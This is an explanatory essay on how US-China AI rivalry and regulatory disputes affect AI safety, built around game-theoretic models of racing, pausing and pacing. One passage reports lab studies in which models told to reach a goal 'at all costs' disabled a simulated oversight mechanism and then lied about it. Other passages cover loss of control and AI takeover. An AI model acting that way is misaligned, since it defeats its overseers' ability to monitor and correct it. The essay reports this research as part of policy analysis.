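# Rivalry over AI leadership and technology regulation, and its effect on AI safety

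## Who is competing over AI, and what the safety concerns are

Since the late 2010s, the governments of the United States and China have treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, and each wants to lead in it. The United States and the European Union (EU) also dispute how strictly governments should regulate technology companies. Both rivalries often appear in the same argument. US senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, argued that America would beat China by innovating faster and that "European-style regulations" would only get in the way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a study of how the idea of an AI race is used in politics, quotes Cruz as an example of American policymakers' routine arguments for light rules at home.

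The competitors hope to win AI supremacy, a lasting lead over other states in AI capability and in the economic and military power it brings. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI through accident, misuse or loss of control. The two aims can conflict because safety work takes time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, points out that a company that holds back a model for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. A country may face a similar choice if it believes other countries are being less careful.

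Rivalry does not always have that effect, though. In 2025 the US government replaced its AI Safety Institute with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) describes this as a shift from safety towards winning. The government continued to test AI, but for a different purpose. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel on AI safety while their countries continued to compete. We therefore need to distinguish between rivalry crowding out safety, only changing what counts as safety, and strengthening it.

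### The technology and its dangers

The rivalry is over general-purpose AI models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write, translate, program or operate a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the specialised chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Few companies can afford this, and a government that controls the supply of chips has leverage over those that can.

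Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers, called its parameters or "weights". Some companies keep the weights secret and sell access to the model, while others publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with published weights, known as an open-weight model. This benefits researchers and poorer countries, but the developer cannot recall the model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

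Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) found a marked increase in the number of companies that openly aim for superintelligence.

In AI safety, an accident is a failure that nobody intended. In one medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the questions. The danger grows with AI agents, systems that act on a computer or in the world with little supervision, because a person may have no chance to catch a mistake before it does damage.

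Misuse occurs when someone uses an AI system to cause harm, even though the system may be working as intended. In 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with additional safeguards.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The evidence on this risk comes mostly from laboratories. Researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs" and found that some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about having done so. Bengio and colleagues do not count this as loss of control, which would require a system to combine several such behaviours over long periods outside the laboratory. They judged that the systems of the time could not do this, but their evidence stops at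 the end of 2025 and so does not cover models released in 2026.

They name three conditions for the more serious scenarios: a system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Competition most clearly affects the third condition. A company or ministry that expects a lasting advantage from adopting AI early has a reason to connect it to important infrastructure sooner and to spend less on limiting what it can do there.

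Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). A minority of very high estimates pulled up the mean. Even without the most extreme tenth of the answers, estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

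Other figures are not comparable because they use different thresholds for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025, after three rounds of questions. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. Five of those risks, including the centralisation of power, stayed above 10% even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at the death of more than a tenth of the world's population.

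Some individual researchers give much higher estimates. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, with no date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years. Williams's estimate assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so it is partly a forecast about politics. Axios states in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. These estimates show how divided and worried the field is, but they cannot settle how much safety a country should trade for speed.

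### The competitors

The United States has the leading AI companies. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leaders, and attribute part of their lead to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Of the AI models from 2024 that the research organisation Epoch AI classed as notable, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Official policy is to keep that lead. In a statement opening the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the president calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Emmie Hine, who studies AI governance, sees more continuity between administrations than the change of presidents suggests. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, she notes that the Biden administration wrote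 rules for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and still built its policy around countering China.

China combines state planning with the work of companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which publish strong open-weight models. Its government set out a national AI plan in 2017 and has since regulated algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and facial recognition in separate rules, aiming for both economic development and social stability. Chinese officials talk less about a race than American officials do, and more about international cooperation. Hine attributes this partly to conviction and partly to diplomacy, but Capri thinks Beijing puts its economic interests before AI safety, just as Washington does.

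Neither the United States nor China can easily do without the other. China processes about 90% of the world's rare earth minerals, which are needed to make chips and many other electronics. The American company Nvidia has 92% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on, according to Hine.

The EU has far fewer frontier developers. Its influence comes from its market and from the EU AI Act, the broadest AI law anywhere. Foreign companies must follow the Act to sell in the EU, which is why it is disputed in Washington.

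Companies also compete with each other over AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of firms and the other between two superpowers. This distinction is useful when someone blames China for a hurried release, because competition from Anthropic and Google would give OpenAI reason to hurry even if no Chinese company were competitive.

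### Three meanings of "race"

The term "AI race" can refer to any of three contests, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

The United States and China are racing to build armed forces that can find targets, make decisions and attack faster than the enemy's. Capri calls this open-ended race a prisoner's dilemma because both countries would be safer with restraint, yet each speeds up for fear of what the other will do. Having the best models is not enough to secure a military lead. Kahl and Mitre complain that American security agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the newest models, while the Chinese state obliges civilian industry to serve the military and can turn commercial technology into weapons faster.

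The race for markets is about whose chips, data centres and models the world uses. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant 80% of the world running on American technology. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the actual competition is mostly for markets, where there can be several winners, and that the lead on technical benchmarks changes monthly without lasting benefit to anyone. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise recommends that the United States stop preparing for a sprint to AGI and prepare instead for a marathon to spread AI through the economy.

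The race to superintelligence is the only AI race in which coming first decides the outcome. Amadori and colleagues call the reasoning behind this the dominance doctrine. In this account, AI systems at some point take over the research that improves AI. Progress then compounds, so even a small lead widens until nobody can close it. The leader uses its lead to develop new weapons and defences, and gains what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can disable any opponent with little loss to itself. It can then stop every other AI programme by threat or by force.

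This reasoning depends on the winner keeping control of what it has built. Believers in what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine expect the same rapid progress but think nobody will be able to control a superintelligence in time, so the winner would only be the first to lose control. A third camp, which holds the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the military or economic order, so it sees no decisive advantage to race for. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a country may also lose the race it has started or set off a war by racing. They doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence.

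Politicians blur the three together. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, could refer to any of them. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* finds the same blurring in the 2025 Action Plan, which presents AI dominance as bringing economic, military and geopolitical advantage all at once, as if there were one finish line and one victor. Arbel and Tokson object in Lawfare that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon, and that weapons technology has always spread quickly to other states able to build it. The vagueness is also convenient for the industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used the race story to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, which do not obviously belong together.

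These rivalries differ in what a delay for safety puts at risk. Suppose a government makes a developer spend three more months on testing. In the race for markets, the developer would lose some sales, though it would also lose sales if its product harmed customers. In the military race, the delay could leave a gap that an enemy might exploit, but commanders have their own reasons to refuse a weapon that fails. Under the dominance doctrine, three months could decide the contest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thought a lead of "mere months" might be decisive. Anyone who applies that urgency to rules for commercial chatbots would also need to explain how the two are connected.

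### Chronology

- July 2017: China publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan.
- October 2022: The United States imposes broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both the United States and China sign its declaration.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on safe AI.
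- July 2025: The United States publishes its AI Action Plan, and China follows within days with a Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- September 2026: Trump and President Xi Jinping agree on an AI safety channel and, by the White House's account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), on the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".
- November 2026: The two presidents meet in Shenzhen, where, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates, they remain apart on global rules.

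## How competition can lower safety: the formal models

How much a competitor loses by delaying for safety depends partly on what its rival does in the meantime, and the rival faces the same problem. Game theory is the mathematical study of such linked decisions. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own, even though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

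Researchers have applied game theory to AI races since at least 2013, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In some models, rivals cut precautions even though this leaves all of them worse off. In others, self-interest is enough to make them slow down. The models can show which beliefs and circumstances lead to racing, but not how dangerous the present race is, because their numbers are only illustrative.

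### Precautions as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) introduced the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because their systems never run.

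A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Now let everyone know everyone's capability, and let the leading team be ahead of the second by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the second team, since that is its chance of a safe success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back as long as

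s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can set safety no higher than 0.2 without being overtaken, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it tried 0.6 instead, the second team could win with safety just under 0.5. The second team would do so because its expected result would be just under 0.5, compared with 0.3 if the leader won. The leader would then have to cut its own safety, and the two teams would keep cutting until the leader reached 0.2. By then, the leader's expected result would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, and the second team's from 0.3 to 0.1.

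This is a race to the bottom in its simplest form. Under the formula, either lower enmity or a larger lead would stop it. Complete safety would be possible with the same small lead if enmity were 0.1, or with a lead of 0.5 at the original enmity. Armstrong and colleagues consider reducing enmity more promising, and suggest sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They also suggest steering research towards methods in which skipping precautions gains little speed.

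### To race or to pause

Governments rarely set precautions on a sliding scale. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give two states a simpler choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make their work as safe as possible. If a state races and wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. A state that pauses may still reach superintelligence first, and its system is then assumed to be safe.

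A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. C has no upper limit, so this loss can exceed anything a state could win.

The plainest case has two equal rivals, a prize that goes entirely to the winner (W = 1) and almost no uncertainty, so that a racing state always beats a pausing one. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival gets 0.85 − 0.15C, and the rival gets −0.15C. If both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15C. The results for a moderate and a more serious catastrophe are:

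| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Pause | Race | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Race | Race | 0.275 | −0.025 |

With C = 1, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.275, although each would get 0.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause does not help, because each state would gain by breaking it.

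With C = 3, a state does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. This is a trust dilemma, with one equilibrium in which both pause and another in which both race. Pausing becomes the better response to a pausing rival when 0.85 − 0.15C falls below 0.5, which happens once C exceeds about 2.3. The general formula in the paper's appendix gives the same threshold. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that each country would have an incentive to cheat. In this model, that is true when C is below the threshold, but above it neither country gains by cheating if each trusts the other to pause.

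Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They adopt two assumptions from people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments, whose main goal is survival, understand this. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control, and the few people who commanded it could overthrow their own country's democracy. A state that took these risks seriously would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

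In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to change what the states gain from cheating, for example through penalties. Inspection could be enough in a trust dilemma, where each state mainly needs to know that the other is keeping its word.

A trust dilemma can still end in a race, and how easily depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that the other will. The payoffs in the table above require much more confidence. For pausing to make sense, a state needs to be 81% sure that its rival will pause at C = 3, 52% sure at C = 5, and about 27% sure at C = 10. Two governments might therefore both prefer a mutual pause, know that they both do, and still race because neither is sure enough that the other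 will pause.

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of such a failure. An American government might see a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as a loss of control, it will build its own.

### Uncertainty and unequal rivals

States gain less from racing when nobody can be sure that it would bring victory. With a modest amount of uncertainty (0.1 on the scale that Roussel and colleagues use), a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of winning. Mutual pausing therefore becomes stable once C passes about 1.6. If C is above about 8.9, a state does best to pause even if its rival is certain to race, because the pausing state might win and so prevent the catastrophe.

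Roussel and colleagues distinguish four situations. In "preemption" both states race, and in "safe harmony" both pause. In "trust" each does what it expects the other to do. In "subversion", which arises only between unequal rivals, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, so a policy of leading by example would fail. If the leader would win an even contest 88% of the time, subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. A catastrophe of that size is enough to make the leader careful, since it will probably win anyway, but not enough to deter a laggard whose only good chance of winning is to cut corners.

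All these thresholds depend on the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as a permanent loss of human control. With a 5% risk, two equal rivals in the simple case would face a prisoner's dilemma until C reached 9. With a 30% risk, the threshold would be about 0.7. Experts' estimates vary far more widely than 5% to 30%, so a government cannot use the model to determine which game it is playing. Two governments may also hold different estimates, so one may believe it faces a prisoner's dilemma while the other believes the problem is one of trust.

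Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. The paper argues that governments now see loss of control as worse than they once did, and cites the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. This is the weakest part of its case, because the United States later revoked its executive order on safe AI and replaced its safety institute. Public concern also doesn't show what value a president or general secretary puts on C.

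### Why a larger disaster may deter nobody

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). The model, which first appeared in December 2025, describes a race already under way. Two players are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it now or let the other do so.

Say that deployment costs I, that a safe AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first, and that the system is safe with probability p. A catastrophe costs each player K. In a race where the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

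- deploying first: pV − (1 − p)K − I
- coming second: −(1 − p)K

The catastrophe, K, appears in both lines because the second player also suffers if the first one fails. K therefore cancels out when a player compares the two, and deploying first is better whenever pV is greater than I. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

With a deployment cost of 1 and an 80% chance of safety, a player deploys as soon as AGI is worth more than 1.25. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 20, deployment has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. At a value of 5, the first player expects to lose 1 by deploying but 4 by letting its rival deploy. Raising the loss from a catastrophe to 200 widens the region, because players still deploy above 1.25 but deployment has a positive expected value only above 51.25.

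In this model, a player deploys sooner if it thinks it is more cautious than its rival, because coming second then carries extra danger. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 5, the threshold falls by half, from 1.25 to 0.625, and it keeps falling as the catastrophe gets larger. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not end the race unless it led governments to change the rewards.

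Two changes would do so. One is a penalty that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system and therefore does not cancel out. The penalty would have to be twice the catastrophe's cost to each player to align the decision with both players' interests. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much to cover a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller deposits would still help. The other change is to split the benefits equally no matter who comes first, so that neither player would have any reason to hurry.

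The cancellation follows from the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy at once with the same risk, so waiting makes nobody safer. Tan contrasts this with a RAND model in which the players decide beforehand whether to start racing, and a severe enough catastrophe makes restraint stable. The table above shows the same cancellation. If the rival races, racing is better than pausing by 0.425 whether C is 1 or 3. The size of the catastrophe matters only if the rival might pause, or if a player's own pause might prevent a disaster.

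Tan's model also does not calculate the best time to deploy. It compares being first with being second at a single moment, so it leaves out the possibility that both players wait another month because their systems are getting safer. It describes the final stage of a nearly tied race well, but it is a poor guide to the years before that.

### Adjusting speed over time

AI companies repeatedly decide how fast to develop AI, and they can watch each other do so. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation with two profit-maximising firms. Writing in September 2026, soon after several company leaders had called for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh asked when competitors would slow down without a government forcing them to. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but they do not model states.

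Each firm can increase its capability at any speed from zero to a maximum, and can change speed at any time. Its profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety research.

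The firms can settle into one of two patterns. In the racing pattern, both always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety research waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance together at the speed of safety research. Which pattern is stable depends on g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed; a, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit; and b, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

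- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is stable and lasting pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both patterns are stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms prefer to race even accounting for the danger, so neither has a reason to agree to pace. Society may still have a great deal to lose, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

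The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever the firm does. If the firm slows down alone, it gives up the gains from its own progress and is still harmed by its rival's progress. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)a.

In an example from the paper, a is 2, b is 1 and safety research moves at half of full speed, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1.0. The hazard is 0.9, so pacing together and racing are both stable. After allowing for the chance of disaster and discounting future income, two equal firms earn 0.40 for each unit of their current profit if they pace together and 0.345 if they race. But a firm with a slight lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only 0.340 until the end of the game, so it races too. When the hazard is between the two limits, the firms therefore face a trust dilemma much like that of the states.

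Under pacing, each firm keeps to the agreed speed because it expects the other to race as soon as it cheats. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. If capability is already far ahead of safety research, the firms prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth during which a disaster could still happen.

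In this model more danger leads to more restraint. This seems to contradict Tan, but the situations differ in what one player can achieve by holding back. A leading firm can lower the danger for a time by waiting, because its rival cannot yet cause the same kind of disaster. Two players who are level on the last day of a race cannot do this. Fear of disaster should therefore have the most effect early in a race or when one side is clearly ahead, and very little effect in a close finish.

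### What rivals know about each other

Information about a rival can make a race either safer or more dangerous, and the models appear to contradict each other about which. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, with the range of capability measured against the speed that a team gains by dropping all its precautions:

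| Teams | Enmity | Range of capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' cannot tell whether cutting precautions would change the result. When all capabilities are public, two teams that are almost level cut their precautions heavily. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut precautions in the hope of winning. Public knowledge is less safe than private knowledge in the first row of the table but safer in the second, where the teams are less hostile and differ less in capability.

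Part of this result comes from the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023; journal version 2024) replaces that rule with a chance of winning that rises with the lead. The "decisiveness" of the race is how steeply that chance rises. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6, and 99% at 50.

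They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, above a decisiveness of about 6 in the example they plot. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because rivals who discover a wide gap compete less, and those who discover a narrow one know that a small cut in safety would not gain them much. Complete ignorance was never riskier than private knowledge, but this case serves mainly as a comparison, since a real laboratory knows at least something about its own progress.

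Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States hurried its own programme, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Better information would probably have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, intensified competition by showing the Americans that they were close behind, which led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they do not test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it.

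Fudenberg and Koh found that openness can also help sustain a pacing arrangement. In one version of their model, a firm's rival sees its progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly breaks the arrangement can use that time to build a lead that its rival never closes, and the longer the delay, the more it gains by cheating. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers are as in the example above, pacing survives only when the delay is shorter than about 0.6, where 1 is the time a firm at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper limit, but it fails however short the delay if the hazard is below the lower limit.

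The two findings are compatible because the players use the information differently. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team sets its precautions only once. A team that knows its rival's capability can work out how far it must cut precautions to win, and no one can respond later, so the knowledge raises the risk. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, firms keep watching each other and can retaliate, so a firm that expects its rival to notice cheating has less reason to cheat.

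Tan's remarks on monitoring fit this pattern. Reliable proof that a rival is years away from AGI would let the leader slow down and concentrate on safety, but proof that the rival is about to deploy could start a rush. An agreement that relies on openness, however it is verified, therefore needs something else to give the parties a reason to keep to it near the end of the race, and Tan proposes a promise to share the benefits.

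A close race can also be less dangerous than one in which a rival trails. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up. When they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version in the hope of getting ahead, and the shared danger falls if it draws level. This gamble resembles the subversion that Roussel and colleagues describe. The formula D/e does not capture the danger from capable laggards, because in it a wider lead always makes the leader safer.

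One response is to give the laggard a reason to stay out of the race. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides gain enough from this bargain to keep it without outside enforcement.

### Assumptions the models share

Most of these models treat each competitor as a single player with a single aim, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real country contains many. An American president faces an election every four years, so a policy that serves the country over decades may lose to one that serves the governing party this year. Katzke and Futerman's warning about democracy also suggests that if a superintelligence would give its controllers power over their fellow citizens, those controllers may want to race even when their country would be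 better off not racing.

The risk also depends on the number of competitors, and American AI companies are racing each other as well as China. In the table of disaster risks, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% when teams have no information, and from 42% to 67% when they have full information. An American lead over China does not give any one American company a lead over its American rivals. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would slow these companies only if each government could also control the companies in its own country.

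The models also assume that the players know what they are competing for. Much of the pressure in these models comes from a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, which fits the race to superintelligence much better than the race for markets. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the value of C at which two equal states can both pause falls from 2.3 to 1.3. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would require a very sudden leap in military power that also made nuclear retaliation useless. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up.

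But decisions depend on what people believe about the prize. The Anh Han and co-authors, who studied rewards and punishments in technology races, note that belief in an AI race may lead people to cut corners whether or not the race is real. A government that wrongly thinks the winner will take everything will race anyway, and its rival will then face real competition.

Finally, these models assume a trade-off between safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a fixed rate that firms cannot pay to increase, so they can reduce the danger only by slowing down. In practice, some precautions also make a product or a weapon better.

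A small change to the first model shows how much this could matter. Suppose precautions slow a team down only beyond a safety level of 0.4. A rival then gains nothing by going below 0.4. With the earlier lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can set safety at almost 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 50%. Competition would still wear away precautions, but only those that slow a team down, such as holding back a finished model for months of testing.

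However, making a technology safer does not always reduce the danger as much as expected. Stafford and colleagues found that when rivals are avoiding the riskiest versions of a technology, making those versions safer may tempt the rivals to use them. The extra risk-taking can cancel some or all of the safety gain.

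## Whether a national lead makes AI safer

In the simplest race model, a team that is far enough ahead can take every safety precaution without losing the race. Many people who want the United States to lead in AI apply the same argument to countries, saying that a government with a comfortable lead can pause to run tests that it would have reason to skip if it expected a rival to overtake it within weeks. If they are right, a country could make AI safer by seeking AI supremacy, and rules that slowed the leader could increase the danger.

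### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the case for a national lead in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligent systems to do weapons research as well as AI research, and to compress decades of military progress into a few years. The essay compares this to the Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition had no more troops and tanks than Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours with 292 dead, against at least 20,000 on the Iraqi side. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

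Such a lead would also give the leader time to work on safety. It could use part of the lead to pause for six months at a critical point, or to move much of its compute from building stronger systems to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither side would dare to do this in a close race. Aschenbrenner writes that the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could decide the outcome, and that two months would leave "no margin at all for safety".

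The essay's political argument is that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Coups and revolts have ended past dictatorships, but a ruler with superintelligence could command robot soldiers and police that never disobey, and could use near-perfect lie detection to find every dissenter. Aschenbrenner objects that nobody knows which values are right, so societies need to be able to correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would prevent. His objection does not depend on Western values being better.

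Finally, the leader could set the rules. Aschenbrenner considers an early safety treaty fanciful, because a country that broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. But once the United States had clearly won, he argues, it could promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. There is a precedent in nuclear policy, where the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime.

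The idea soon won support from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 the commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote this recommendation, along with two more recent defenders of American leadership. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The following month President Trump said that the United States was leading China "and all others" and would continue to lead.

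There is also a technical argument for speed, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and then opposes. Safety researchers may need to study the most capable models, because findings about weaker models may not hold for stronger ones, and may also need them as research assistants. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

None of this amounts to a case against all precautions. Aschenbrenner wants much tighter security at AI companies and expects that a pause may be necessary. The race argument goes further, since it holds that a country must limit its safety rules in order to stay ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri identifies three premises that this argument needs:

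- a burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that lasts;
- safety rules slow development enough to affect the race;
- reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri rejects all three, but the evidence against them is not equally strong.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence on the first premise is how quickly Chinese models caught up in 2024. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes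 this to falling costs, openly published research, leaks and researchers moving between countries.

The American lead did not disappear during 2025, as it would have if that trend had continued. Percentage scores had also exaggerated the convergence, because the gap between two models' scores shrinks as both approach full marks.

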